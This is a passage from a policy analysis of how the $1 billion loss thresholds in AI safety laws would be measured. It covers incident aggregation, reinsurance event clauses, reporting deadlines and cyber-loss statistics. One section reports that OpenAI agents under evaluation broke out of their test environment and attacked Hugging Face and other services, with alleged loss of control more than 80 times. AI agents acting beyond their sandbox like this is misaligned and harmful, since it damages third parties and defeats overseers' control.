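Counting only the added loss has a different problem, because nobody can observe the attack that would have happened without the model. In the logistics example, the added loss exceeds $1 billion if the older tools would have caused less than $200 million of damage, so investigators who disagree about the hackers' skill may also disagree about whether the attack qualifies. The added loss also depends on which alternatives the hackers are assumed to have had. If they could have switched to a rival's equally capable model, the first model's added loss is zero. The rival could make the same argument, and then neither company's model would be responsible for any of the $1.2 billion. SB 53 avoids this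 result for information, because it doesn't accept another foundation model as an alternative source, but it has no matching rule for a model's own actions.

The whole loss is the more practical measure for an incident report because investigators can estimate it from what happened, but the added loss is more useful when deciding whether to release a model because it is the part that withholding the model could prevent.

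### Where one incident ends

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats the phrase "a single incident" from California's SB 53, and neither defines an incident. SB 1047's clause on critical infrastructure was broader, covering "a cyberattack or series of cyberattacks", so an assessor could have added up the damage from successive attacks on ten power companies. The original RAISE Act had no single-incident limit, and neither does the June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act.

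Suppose copies of one model, working without supervision, commit 10,000 frauds of $150,000 each. The victims lose $1.5 billion, and SB 53 covers theft by false pretence. Under the June draft, an assessor adds up all the losses, and the total passes the threshold. Under SB 53, the losses pass only if at least 6,667 of the frauds belong to the same incident. If the frauds were split evenly between two incidents, each would come to $750 million and neither would qualify.

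Whether the frauds count as one incident would depend largely on their circumstances. Most people would call them one operation if one criminal group starts all the copies on the same day with the same instructions. But if 10,000 unrelated people each set up an agent that happens to cheat somebody, it is hard to see the frauds as a single incident.

The hardest case is probably a faulty update that makes copies of the model in thousands of companies start deceiving customers. The frauds have different victims, dates and lies, but one mistake caused them all. To treat them as one incident, a regulator could point out that the copies have identical weights and that SB 53 refers to "a frontier model" doing something on the list, which need not mean one running copy. The developer could answer that the word "single" would have almost no effect if sharing a model were enough to make many frauds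 one incident.

Insurers have trouble with the same distinction. The Cyber Industry Steering Group's white paper *Multi-client targeted attacks* discusses phishing, in which attackers trick people into handing over passwords or payment details. Attackers may choose companies with similar processes so that one approach works on many of them. The group warns that such events may be hard to tell apart from a rise in "attritional activity", the insurance term for a steady run of ordinary losses. The distinction may be getting more important. Intelligent Insurer's *Systemic cyber risk evolving from large one-off events to rapid-fire smaller events* (2026) describes a shift towards smaller, more frequent events that affect particular industries. A single-incident threshold could miss such losses even when they total billions.

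The June draft drops the limit and has no time limit either, so losses from a popular model could accumulate for years until routine fraud passed $1 billion. A threshold meant for catastrophes would then also cover a long run of ordinary crime. The draft would let the Secretary of Commerce set "thresholds, methodologies, and other considerations" for assessing catastrophic risk, which might include a rule for grouping losses, but that power would expire three years after enactment.

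### How reinsurers define one event

Reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, have argued for decades about what counts as one event. Under a common contract called excess of loss, the reinsurer pays only when the losses from one event exceed an agreed sum. SB 53's threshold has much the same structure, as do most recent cyber catastrophe bonds, which according to the Geneva Association pay out if the loss from a single major cyber event passes a set amount.

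The lawyer Menzies (2024) explains in *Landmark Commercial Court decision on COVID-19 BI loss aggregation* that these contracts usually have two separate tests. A common-cause clause identifies losses with the same origin, and an hours clause limits the period in which they must occur. Standard periods are 72, 96 or 168 hours, and up to 504 hours (21 days) for some hazards. If a hurricane lasts 144 hours and the limit is 72, the insurer must divide its losses into two events, each of which has to exceed the agreed sum. If the storm did $750 million of damage in each half, neither event would reach a $1 billion threshold, even though the total was $1.5 billion.

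The common-cause wording can matter just as much. English courts describe an "event" as something that "happens at a particular time, at a particular place, in a particular way". Some contracts instead use "originating cause", which is usually broader and can include losses at different times and places. A sample clause in Law Insider's *Common use of Loss Occurrence Clause in Contracts* covers a "series of disasters, accidents or losses arising out of one event", but only within 168 consecutive hours and within one American state or Canadian province and its neighbours.

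The table applies these rules to the faulty update, assuming that it led to 1,000 frauds a week for ten weeks.

| Rule | Largest total it produces | Above $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| Each fraud is a separate event | $150,000 | No |
| One event, limited to 168 hours | $150 million | No |
| One originating cause, no time limit | $1.5 billion | Yes |
| No single-incident limit, as in the June 2026 draft | $1.5 billion | Yes |

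A reinsurance dispute over COVID-19 losses shows how courts handle losses that continue long after an event begins. The insurers Covéa and Markel had paid businesses that closed in March 2020 and wanted their reinsurers to share the cost. *Covid-19 a catastrophe for reinsurers but just the one catastrophe*, by the law firm Keoghs, reports that each insurer had to show more than £10 million of losses from one catastrophe, and that each contract had a 168-hour (one-week) limit. The reinsurers argued that a closed pub suffers a new loss every day, so only a week's losses could count. One arbitration tribunal accepted this argument and another rejected it.

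Mr Justice Foxton, in the Commercial Court, held that the whole loss occurred when the premises first closed, although the closure lasted months. Menzies notes that reinsurers already treated lost income after physical damage this way, because otherwise six months of interruption would be split into at least 60 periods of 72 hours. The Court of Appeal upheld the award in Covéa's favour, according to the law firm Stewarts' *Court of Appeal determines Covid-19 pandemic was a catastrophe under reinsurance contract*. A similar rule for AI incidents would limit how long an attack can last and still count as one incident, without excluding later losses that result from it.

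Foxton also held that a catastrophe need not be sudden or violent, as long as there is a "radical discontinuity" with what came before. But he distinguished between losses that arise from a catastrophe and unrelated losses that are catastrophic only when added together. On that reasoning, the 10,000 unrelated users could not count as one catastrophe, but the faulty update could, because the frauds began with it and presumably stop when the developer withdraws it.

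Some insurers name specific events instead of using general words. Beazley's *Addressing catastrophic cyber risk* defines a "Catastrophic Cyber Event" as either an outage of a major cloud provider for more than 72 hours or contagious malware in an operating system that seriously disrupts a state's essential services. This definition is easier to apply, but the 10,000 frauds would not meet either condition. The choice of wording can also change the totals. According to Insurance Insider US, the risk-modelling company CyberCube estimates that the strictest wordings could cut American insurers' losses from a one-in-100-year cyber catastrophe by as much as 65%.

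Reinsurance offers tested wording, but William, in *Reinsurance and the Law of Aggregation* (2021), finds inconsistent use of these terms across the market and legal uncertainty in both event-based and cause-based clauses. An insurer sometimes gains by combining losses to get above the agreed sum, and sometimes by separating them to avoid a cap on what the reinsurer pays per event, whereas an AI developer facing a severity threshold would nearly always prefer to separate them.

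### What a developer can know by the reporting deadline

California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from "discovering" a critical safety incident. Illinois's 72-hour deadline runs from when a developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has occurred. New York uses a similar test, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. A developer in Illinois therefore cannot wait for a final total if early facts already indicate losses above $1 billion, but in California it could at least argue that it has not discovered a qualifying incident until losses reach that sum.

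Within 72 hours, a developer whose own agents carried out an attack may know which systems they entered, how long they were there and whether services are down. If a customer was running the model on its own computers, the developer may know only what has been in the news. After 15 days it might also have a list of victims, the length of each outage and some early repair bills. It will rarely know how much income the victims lost, because that information is in their accounts.

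Early estimates can also be badly wrong. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed computers around the world. Early estimates put insurers' losses between $400 million and $1.5 billion. Araullo's *Cyber reinsurance market expands amid new capacity and competition* reports that actual losses were lower than these estimates because few claims materialised. Under a $1 billion threshold, a developer would have reported a catastrophe if it relied on the upper estimate but not if it relied on the lower one.

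In *Cyber risk in the age of AI*, Cordonnier and Davis (2026) expect AI to bring some losses forward by speeding up attacks, but they add that litigation, regulatory action and complex forensic work "do not move at machine speed". Claims can still take years to settle.

The reporting rules in California and Illinois do not require a loss figure. A report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short, plain statement of what happened and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. A developer could therefore report a range, and needs an estimate mainly to decide whether to report at all. The June 2026 draft removes the need for that estimate by defining a critical safety incident without a dollar amount. Even a failure of a model's safeguards would be reportable within 15 days of discovery.

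### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state's complaint describes an attack by about 700 agents that lasted roughly two and a half days.

Causation is fairly simple in the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents carried it out themselves and no outside criminal directed them. Nothing suggests that anyone else was about to make the same attack, so the loss added compared with a world without the model is the whole loss. The attack was also short enough to fit within a 72-hour clause.

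It is less certain which events belong to the incident. Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026) reports that OpenAI found four other services its agents had breached as part of the same incident. The state's complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. A narrow rule would treat these as separate incidents, while a broad common-cause rule might combine those that resulted from the same weakness in OpenAI's test environment.

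A developer may know little about an incident by a deadline. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*, citing Reuters, says OpenAI reportedly did not know about the break-in until Hugging Face published a blog post. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). A 15-day period starting then would have ended on 31 July, three days after OpenAI announced the four other breaches.

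Neither company appears to have published an estimate of the total loss. Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets but affected no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications, and OpenAI reported no effect on service availability. Fortune puts the cost to OpenAI in the millions of dollars. Hugging Face's chief executive asked OpenAI for $100 million, but eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M* describes the request as support for cyber defence across the platform's community, not compensation for a loss. Even if the full $100 million counted, it would be a tenth of SB 53's $1 billion threshold.

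California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November and called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). That does not mean $1 billion of damage was foreseeable, but the lawsuit does not depend on that sum. It relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws and seeks $2,500 for each violation of the unfair competition law by each defendant. The state can seek those penalties without proving how much the break-in cost.

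## Measuring what a cyberattack costs the organisation attacked

After deciding what counts as property and where an incident ends, an assessor still has to estimate what the victim lost. Published averages differ by a factor of up to about 120. Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026) reports that the cyber insurer Coalition put its average claim for 2025 at $116,000. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) puts the average cost of a data breach at $4.99 million. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) puts the average loss for incidents from 2015 to 2024 at $14 million.

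The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) compared studies of cyberattack losses in its October 2020 review, *Cost of a Cyber Incident*. Average losses per incident ranged from about $400,000 to nearly $20 million across the studies, and medians (the middle loss when all are ranked by size) ranged from about $56,000 to $1.9 million. The studies covered different kinds of incident at companies of different sizes, and they counted different costs. The review cannot establish which total is right, because the gaps in those studies carry over into it, but it does show differences in method that a single headline figure would hide.

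Researchers get their figures mainly by interviewing victims, collecting losses that victims have disclosed, or analysing insurance claims.

| | Interviews with victims | Disclosed losses | Insurance claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in | Managers' estimates | Company filings, lawsuits, breach notices | Insurers' payments and reserves |
| What researchers compute | Cost of each activity, added up and averaged | Spread of losses across incidents | Spread of losses, by type of loss and size of company |
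| What they leave out | Very small and very large breaches; attacks that put no records at risk | Most incidents, which have no loss figure; most reputational loss | Costs above the policy's limit or outside its terms; reputational loss |
| Recent result | $4.99 million average | $603,000 median, $14 million average | $83,000 median |

### Interviews with victims

The Ponemon Institute, a research company, has run its survey of breach costs since 2005. IBM, which sells security services, sponsors the survey and analyses the answers. For the 2026 edition, Ponemon conducted more than 3,500 interviews and studied 602 organisations that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026 (IBM, 2026).

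They use a method called activity-based costing. Instead of asking for one total, they identify what an organisation had to do because of the breach and assign a cost to each activity. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) sorts these costs into four categories:

- Detection and escalation covers investigators, audits, crisis management and briefings for the board.
- Notification covers letters and calls to the people affected, and dealings with regulators.
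- Post-breach response covers help desks, credit monitoring, legal fees, discounts and fines.
- Lost business covers revenue lost while systems are down, the cost of losing and replacing customers, and damage to reputation and goodwill.

To keep the organisation's accounts confidential, interviewees mark a point on a number line rather than reveal an exact sum, and the researchers read a value off it. The researchers also ask for a separate estimate of indirect and opportunity costs. In 2025 the four categories, in the order above, averaged $1.47 million, $390,000, $1.2 million and $1.38 million, for a total of $4.44 million. The 2026 total was 12% higher. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) attributes 63% of that total to detection, escalation and lost business.

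The lost-business category is useful to anyone applying a dollar threshold, because the other two methods miss most of what a company loses when customers stop trusting it. It also relies most on guesswork. An investigator's fee appears on an invoice, but a finance director has to extrapolate the value of lost customers from how many left and how many new ones failed to arrive, and may blame the breach for some who would have left anyway. An informed guess is still probably closer to the truth than the zero that would come from counting only invoices. Share-price studies and records of departing customers offer other ways to estimate the same loss.

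IBM acknowledges weaknesses in the sample. Ponemon chooses organisations by judgement, so nobody can calculate a margin of error. It has not tested whether the organisations that decline to take part have different costs, and IBM believes the sample leans towards companies with more mature security programmes. The participants change every year, which may explain some of the 9% fall in the average cost in 2025 and the 12% rise in 2026. But the promise of confidentiality brings in companies that would never publish their costs.

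The more serious limitation for a $1 billion threshold is that Ponemon excludes very large breaches. The largest in the 2026 edition exposed 115,380 records. Excluding them makes sense if the aim is to tell an ordinary company what to budget for, because one huge loss can distort the average. Adding a single company with a $1.7 billion loss to the 602 in the survey would raise the average cost from $4.99 million to about $7.8 million, even if the other companies' losses stayed the same. But the exclusion also means that the survey offers almost no evidence about breaches anywhere near $1 billion.

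### Losses that victims disclose

Public records include some very expensive incidents. *Examining the costs and causes of cyber incidents* (2016), by Sasha Romanosky of the RAND Corporation, used a commercial database of about 12,000 incidents. The typical incident cost the company less than $200,000, about as much as it spent on IT security in a year. Surveys at the time suggested costs in the millions. Romanosky's average was also in the millions, because a few incidents were extremely expensive.

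CISA sponsored a 2025 study by the Cyentia Institute, another research company, that uses a later version of the same database. The database now holds more than 150,000 incidents, compiled from breach disclosures, company filings, litigation and freedom-of-information requests. Cyentia converted the losses to 2024 dollars and found that the median loss between 2015 and 2024 was $603,000, and that one incident in twenty cost more than $32 million.

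Most of the incidents have no loss figure. The figures that exist usually cover costs that are easy to find in public records, such as response costs, lost revenue and legal settlements. The Institute classes lost revenue as a direct loss, so its "direct" losses are not comparable with those of a study that counts only repairs and theft as direct.

Missing costs make each recorded loss too small, but missing incidents probably make the typical loss look too large, because a listed company has to tell investors about a huge loss but can often keep quiet about a minor one. Still, many of the figures come from audited accounts or court papers, which outsiders can check. The Institute also argues that the records are more complete for major incidents, which are the only ones relevant to a $1 billion threshold.

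The estimated loss from a cyberattack can depend heavily on the source of the data. For 2024, the Institute's usual database gave a median loss of $950,000, while a second set of incidents, which the monitoring service Feedly had gathered largely from media coverage, gave $28.5 million. The difference is not surprising, because journalists mostly write about big disruptions. A trend line in the same study gives a third median for 2024, almost $3 million.

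Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2020), a special edition of the series covering the largest losses, examines 103 extreme events from 2015 to 2019, with combined losses of $18 billion. The median loss was $47 million, and only five events reached $1 billion. The companies' own conduct seems to have made a large difference. The median loss was $109 million where there were signs of a botched response and $39 million elsewhere. An assessor predicting a loss would therefore need to know something about the competence of both the attacker and the victim.

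NotPetya, malicious software that spread through company networks in 2017, caused $3.5 billion of the losses in that study, divided among several companies. SB 53 counts property losses regardless of who bears them, so an attack like NotPetya could pass the threshold even if no single victim lost $1 billion. A count of companies with billion-dollar losses will therefore miss some billion-dollar incidents.

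### Losses that insurers pay

Insurance claims cover thousands of small incidents that never appear in a newspaper or a company filing. In a long-running study, the cyber-risk company NetDiligence (2025) analysed 10,402 claims, of which 9,171 cost at least $1,000. The law firm MLT Aikins reports that the claims ranged from less than $1,000 to more than $500 million. Companies with revenue of $2 billion or more made 2% of the claims but accounted for 51% of the total cost.

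Because of that concentration, a few more claims from companies with revenue above $2 billion could change the overall average considerably. Insurers decide whether to take part and how many of their claims to share. In its coverage of the study, Carrier Management (2025) appeals to them to share more, especially claims from companies of that size.

Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) draws on a larger set of 69,683 American claims for incidents between January 2019 and October 2025, of which about 38,000 have recorded losses. The analysts estimate each loss by adding the deductible, the first part of a loss, which the customer pays, to what the insurer paid or set aside. The median loss was $83,000, a tenth of losses were above $920,000 and one in forty was above $5 million. The analysts leave out claims on which the insurer paid nothing, because they know only that those losses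 were smaller than the deductible. Including them would probably have lowered the median.

Claims data have the advantage that someone with a reason to doubt each figure has checked it. This is particularly valuable for business interruption, which made up 32% of known losses in Verizon's claims data for 2024, up from 21% a year earlier. An adjuster typically uses past sales to estimate what the company would have sold, then subtracts what it did sell and the costs it avoided.

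Suppose a factory that sells $2 million of goods a day has to stop for ten days. It misses $20 million of sales but saves $12 million on materials and other costs, so it loses $8 million. If it makes up a quarter of the missing sales the following month, the loss falls to $6 million. The factory might well report the $20 million in its press release. An assessor who finds "lost revenue" in a filing or a survey needs to know whether it means sales or profit, because in this case the missed sales are more than three times the final loss.

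Verizon describes its figures as a floor. Insurers pay only for what a policy covers, up to a limit, and the data leave out uninsured costs and damage to reputation. The limits matter most for the largest losses. Among claims for attacks and outages that spread through software suppliers, the top 2.5% were above $100 million, and Verizon warns that these amounts reflect policy limits rather than the victims' full losses.

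Claims also take time to settle. Legal liability and fines fell from 11% of known losses for 2023 to 4% for 2024, but Verizon cautions that lawsuits can lag years behind a breach. The 2024 figure may rise as more cases finish.

An insurer's average depends heavily on its customers. Coalition's $116,000 comes from a pool of more than 100,000 policyholders. Chubb's American claims from companies with revenue of at least $1 billion averaged about $4.4 million in 2025, twice the 2024 figure, according to a March article in Insurance Journal (2026). Losses also vary with the type of attack. Ransomware events, in which criminals lock a victim's systems and demand payment, lasted 25 days and cost $5.3 million on average, and the largest single loss was above $500 million, according to figures from the broker Willis in a June article in Insurance Journal (2026). Coalition's average is a reasonable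 guide for a small firm buying insurance, but a poor one for an AI developer estimating how much its model could cost a multinational.

### Why cost per record fails for large breaches

A popular shortcut is to multiply the number of stolen records by an average cost per record. In IBM's 2025 edition, a record of a customer's personal information cost $160. In 2017, hackers took the personal data of roughly 147 million people from Equifax, an American credit-reporting company. The shortcut gives:

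147 million × $160 = $23.5 billion

Equifax had disclosed costs of about $1.7 billion by the end of 2019. That is about a fourteenth of the estimate, and less than $12 a record.

The shortcut fails because many costs hardly depend on the number of records. Suppose every breach costs $3.9 million for investigators, lawyers and lost business, plus $4 for each record. A breach of 25,000 records then costs $4 million, or $160 a record, while one of 147 million records costs $592 million, or just over $4 a record. Real costs are less tidy, since a larger company usually faces larger legal bills, but the pattern is similar. Romanosky found that a breach with 10% more records cost only about 3% more.

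IBM warns against applying its per-record figure to breaches of millions of records, because the study contains none. Within the range that Ponemon studied, the figure gives a small company a quick first estimate. Outside that range, it would make a $1 billion threshold far too easy to pass. At $160 per record, a breach of 6.25 million records would reach the threshold. Breaches of that size are fairly common, but Cyentia Institute found only five events in five years that cost $1 billion. The per-record figure also gives a loss of zero for an attack that shuts down a factory without exposing any records.

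Insurance data, by contrast, would have understated Equifax's loss. The company had $125 million of cyber insurance above a $7.5 million deductible, so a study that adds the deductible to the insurer's payment would have recorded a loss of $132.5 million.

| Way of measuring the Equifax breach | Result | Above $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| $160 for each record | $23.5 billion | Yes |
| Costs that Equifax disclosed | About $1.7 billion | Yes |
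| Insurance payment plus deductible | $132.5 million | No |

The disclosed figure is the most credible of these, but it does not measure the "damage to, or loss of, property" that SB 53 requires. It includes legal settlements and heavy spending on technology and security, and the hackers copied the data without destroying it. On a narrow reading of SB 53, the breach might have involved very little property damage, even though it cost the company $1.7 billion.

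### Why averages mislead near $1 billion

In all this data, a few incidents cost hundreds of times as much as the typical one, which pulls the average far above the median. Statisticians call such losses heavy-tailed. A common model for them is the lognormal distribution, in which the natural logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. It suits losses that are the product of several quantities, such as a company's daily profit, the number of days it is closed and the share of its business affected.

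If the logarithm of the loss has mean μ and standard deviation σ (a measure of how widely the values are spread), the median loss is exp(μ) and the mean loss, or average, is exp(μ + σ²/2). Dividing one by the other gives:

mean ÷ median = exp(σ²/2)

When σ is 1, the average is about 1.6 times the median. When σ is 2, it is about 7.4 times the median, 84% of incidents cost less than the average, and the most expensive 1% account for more than a third of all losses.

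Cyentia Institute's average of $14 million is about 23 times its median, which corresponds to a σ of 2.5 if losses follow a lognormal curve. With that σ, one incident in twenty should cost more than about $37 million, but the observed figure is $32 million. The Institute also found a bump among the smaller losses that a lognormal curve does not have. It traced the bump to a growing number of low-cost accidental disclosures, and suggested that newer laws forcing companies to report minor incidents may explain the growth.

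The largest claims in Verizon's data are bigger than a lognormal curve fitted to the other claims would predict. The median and the upper percentiles fit a σ of about 2, which would put the average near $610,000. Verizon withholds the actual average but says it runs to seven figures, so it must be at least $1 million. Anyone who used the fitted curve to estimate the chance of a $1 billion loss could easily put it too low.

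The cost of an average breach is therefore nearly irrelevant to whether a model poses a catastrophic risk. One attack on a sufficiently large company could cause $1 billion in damage, as much as 200 breaches at IBM's average.

An assessor can make a more useful estimate by choosing a plausible victim and working out how long its systems would be down, how much profit it makes in a day and what it would cost to restore them, then comparing the result with losses at similar companies. Among companies with revenue above $10 billion, Cyentia Institute found a median loss of $2.2 million, and one incident in twenty cost more than $266 million. Even $266 million is little more than a quarter of the $1 billion threshold, so most attacks that pass it will probably do so only when the total includes losses at other organisations.

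## Measuring the loss of reputation

Surveys such as IBM's rely on managers' estimates of reputational loss. Economists also infer it from the fall in a company's share price, or study how its customers and lenders behave.

### How an event study works

An event study estimates how much a piece of news changed a company's market value, the total price of its shares. Investors value a share by the profits they expect, so a fall in market value after an attack is an estimate of the profits they expect the company to lose because of it. The main difficulty is removing the part of the fall that would have happened anyway.

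Researchers start with the share's normal behaviour. Over a period before the attack, such as the 120 days in *Regulation of data breach publication*, they relate the share's daily return (its percentage change in price) to the return of the whole market:

expected return = α + β × market return

Here β is how strongly the share tends to follow the market, and α is its average return when the market doesn't move. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected return. Researchers add up the abnormal returns over a short window, often from the day before the announcement to the day after, and multiply the sum by the company's market value before the news.

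Suppose a company worth $40 billion announces a breach, and its α is zero and its β is 1.2.

| | Day before | Day of the news | Day after | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market return | −0.5% | −1.0% | +0.5% | −1.0% |
| Expected return | −0.6% | −1.2% | +0.6% | −1.2% |
| Actual return | −0.8% | −3.7% | +0.3% | −4.2% |
| Abnormal return | −0.2% | −2.5% | −0.3% | −3.0% |

3% × $40 billion = $1.2 billion

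This loss would pass SB 53's $1 billion threshold if the act did not exclude lost equity value. Using the actual fall of 4.2% would have overstated the loss, at $1.68 billion, by including that week's decline in the wider stock market.

*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out that an event study measures the cost that investors expect, not the actual cost. It works only if the company is listed, the breach is announced and no other important news comes out during the period measured.

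The method estimates average losses much better than the loss from a single incident, which is a bigger problem for a legal threshold. Dewan and Ali (2025), in *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News*, examined 776 news reports of attacks on American companies. The average abnormal return over three days was −0.30%, but individual returns ranged from −28% to +33%, with a standard deviation of 3.8 percentage points. For a $40 billion company, one standard deviation is about $1.5 billion, so random movement alone could easily push the estimated loss above $1 billion or hide a real loss of that size.

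### What share prices show

Most event studies find a small fall in share price. *Stock market reactions to favorable and unfavorable information security events* (2021), a systematic review of 80 studies, reports that 75% found a significant effect, mainly within two days of the event. *The Economic Impact of DeFi Crime Events on Decentralized Autonomous Organizations (DAOs)* (2025) cites a separate analysis that pooled 63 studies and found an average abnormal return of −0.953%.

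One of the most detailed studies is *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks*, by Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2021). They checked the date of each attack against newswires because wrong dates can hide a market reaction. Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues used newer incidents and stricter statistical tests in *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*. Since 2023, American companies have had to make a filing when an incident is important to investors, and Block (2025) studied these filings in *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents*.

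| Study | Incidents | Window | Average change in share price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kamiya and colleagues | 165 attacks, 2005–2017 | 3 days | −0.84% |
| Maréchal and colleagues | 167 incidents, 2012–2022 | 3 days | −0.74% |
| Dewan and Ali | 776 news reports, 2012–2022 | 3 days | −0.30% |
| Block | 54 filings, to November 2025 | 7 days | −3.07%, not adjusted for the market |

Block's larger figure comes from small companies. Those worth less than $2 billion fell by 7.5% on average, while larger ones rose by 0.4%. Even a $2 billion company would lose only $150 million if it fell by 7.5%. A victim would have to be worth about $119 billion to lose $1 billion of market value at the average fall Kamiya and colleagues found, and about $333 billion at Dewan and Ali's average. If lost market value counted towards a dollar threshold, whether an attack reached it would often depend more on the victim's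 size than on the attack's severity.

Maréchal and colleagues also challenge the usual claim that the average fall is statistically significant. Similar companies' shares tend to move together, so 167 incidents provide less evidence than 167 independent ones would. Shares also swing more widely around bad news, so a fall of any given size is less unusual. After correcting for both, Maréchal and colleagues could no longer distinguish the average fall from zero. The estimated fall stayed about the same size, so the result shows that the evidence is weaker than earlier studies suggested, but it doesn't show that attacks cost shareholders nothing.

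Some kinds of attack have clearer effects. When hackers took financial information, such as card numbers, Kamiya and colleagues found an average fall of 1.1%, compared with a statistically insignificant 0.2% in other cases. Maréchal and colleagues found a significant effect only for data breaches, at −1.3%. The mean loss was $1.9 billion but the median was $105 million, because a few very large companies dominated the total. Their study found no significant effect for ransomware, although it can shut a company down for weeks. The attacks that cost the most in interrupted business may therefore not be the ones that damage trust the most.

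The evidence is less clear on how long the falls last. In Dewan and Ali's data, the effect was no longer statistically significant over 11 days, and over 21 days the average was only −0.19%. Maréchal and colleagues found that shares fell for about three days and then levelled off without rebounding. Their literature review cites a fall of 3.5% over a year, and *The Economic Impact of DeFi Crime Events on Decentralized Autonomous Organizations (DAOs)* cites another study that found 15% to 18%. These long-run figures deserve less confidence than the short-run ones because many other events can affect a company's share price over a year.

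### The residual method

Even an accurate event study measures more than reputational loss, because market value also falls when investors expect fines, lawsuits and repair bills. The residual method subtracts those costs from the fall in market value and counts the rest as reputational loss.

Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, applied this method to companies that American authorities had pursued for false accounts. The 384 companies with enough data lost a total of $152.5 billion of market value when the news came out. Fines explained $5.0 billion of this and shareholders' lawsuits $8.6 billion. Another $37.4 billion was a correction of share prices that the false accounts had inflated, which would have happened even if nobody trusted the companies less.

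$152.5 billion − $5.0 billion − $8.6 billion − $37.4 billion = $101.5 billion

Two-thirds of the fall was therefore reputational loss, which Karpoff and colleagues define as the present value of lower sales and higher contracting and financing costs. The correction is the hardest part to estimate, but even when they assumed that each dollar of false assets had inflated the share price by 50% more, reputational loss was still over five times the legal penalties.

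For a cyberattack, the researcher also subtracts the cost of repairs from the fall in market value. Target lost $890 million of market value on the day in 2013 that it disclosed the theft of 70 million customers' data, according to slides by Kamiya and colleagues. They put the retailer's IT upgrade at $100 million and its legal and other expenses at $292 million, which leaves a reputational loss of $498 million. The same slides show that Target's annual operating profit fell by $1.59 billion after the breach. The reputational loss is about half of a $1 billion threshold, while the fall in profit is well above it, though profit can fall for many other reasons.

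The method assumes that the share price fell only because of the event, that investors forecast the fines and other costs correctly on average, and that the rest of the fall is all loss of reputation. After a cyberattack, the rest could include income lost while systems were down. It could also include a correction like the one for false accounts, if investors realized from the attack that they had overestimated the company's security.

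Kamiya and colleagues produced a much larger estimate from 75 attacks after which the victim's shares fell. The victims lost $104 billion of market value, and known costs explained only about 1% of it. The remainder probably overstates reputational loss. Costs were known for only 21 of the attacks, and the calculation apparently counted the other 54 as costing nothing. *Quantifying the Multidimensional Impact of Cyber Attacks in Digital Financial Services*, a review of such methods, also warns that the known costs may be too low. More seriously, the calculation leaves out attacks after which shares rose. Many shares would fall over any three days even if no investor cared about the attack, so adding up only the falls counts random movement as loss.

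### Lost customers and dearer loans

Measuring reputational loss from customers' behavior avoids the guesswork about investors. *Transient Customer Response to Data Breaches of Their Information* examines breaches in India. After hackers breached a food-delivery platform, digital payments fell by 9% relative to cash, but the gap disappeared within three months. Breaches at a bank and an online grocer had even weaker effects. Molitor, in *Customer responses and economic consequences of data breach announcements*, found that after a hospitality company disclosed a breach of more than 380 million records, its revenue fell for about two months and then recovered.

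Customers may also stay with the company but change how they buy from it. *The effect of a data breach announcement on customer behavior* (Janakiraman, Lim and Rishika, 2018) compares a retailer's customers whose data was stolen by hackers with those whose data was safe. The affected customers spent less overall, but they moved some of their spending to the retailer's unaffected sales channels. An assessor who looked only at the breached channel would therefore overstate the loss. However, the comparison cannot detect any fall in trust that both groups shared.

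These results point to smaller and shorter losses than the residual method suggests. Walton College's *Understanding Short-Term Shock and Long-Term Recovery After Data Breaches* notes that customers may return because leaving is inconvenient, rather than because they trust the company again. But the dollar total depends on whether they keep buying.

The case of the South Korean mobile operator SK Telecom shows how a company can lose many customers with little loss to the economy. After a breach in April 2025, it lost 800,000 mobile customers according to TelecomTV's *SKT pins 2026 hopes on AI after annus horribilis* (2026), or about 650,000 according to Asia Business Daily's *Operating Profit Plunges 41% Last Year Due to Hacking Fallout*. Digital Today's *Korea mobile carriers hacking and subscriber shifts split earnings* reports that SK Telecom's revenue fell by 4.7%, or about $570 million,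 in 2025, while the combined revenue of the country's three carriers rose by 3%. KT, one of the rivals that had gained customers, then had a breach too and lost more than 270,000 customers, mostly to SK Telecom, according to TelecomTV's *SK Telecom claws back mobile subs as KT suffers*. Digital Today reports that SK Telecom told investors many of the customers it gained had left it after its own breach.

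A company can also pay to keep its customers. After a breach affecting 33.7 million people, the online retailer Coupang offered vouchers worth about $1.17 billion, according to Inside Retail Asia's *How South Korea's e-commerce giant Coupang is paying for a data disaster* (2026). The number of active customers still fell in the first quarter of 2026, but revenue was 8% higher than a year earlier, according to Digital Today. Chief executive Bom Kim said that most of the members who left had come back (Barchart's *The 5 most interesting analyst questions from Coupang's Q1 earnings call* (2026)). An assessor who counted only departed customers might find a small loss, while one who counted the vouchers at face value would find a loss above $1 billion. The vouchers cost Coupang less than their face value, since some customers won't use them and Coupang pays less than the retail price for the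 goods.

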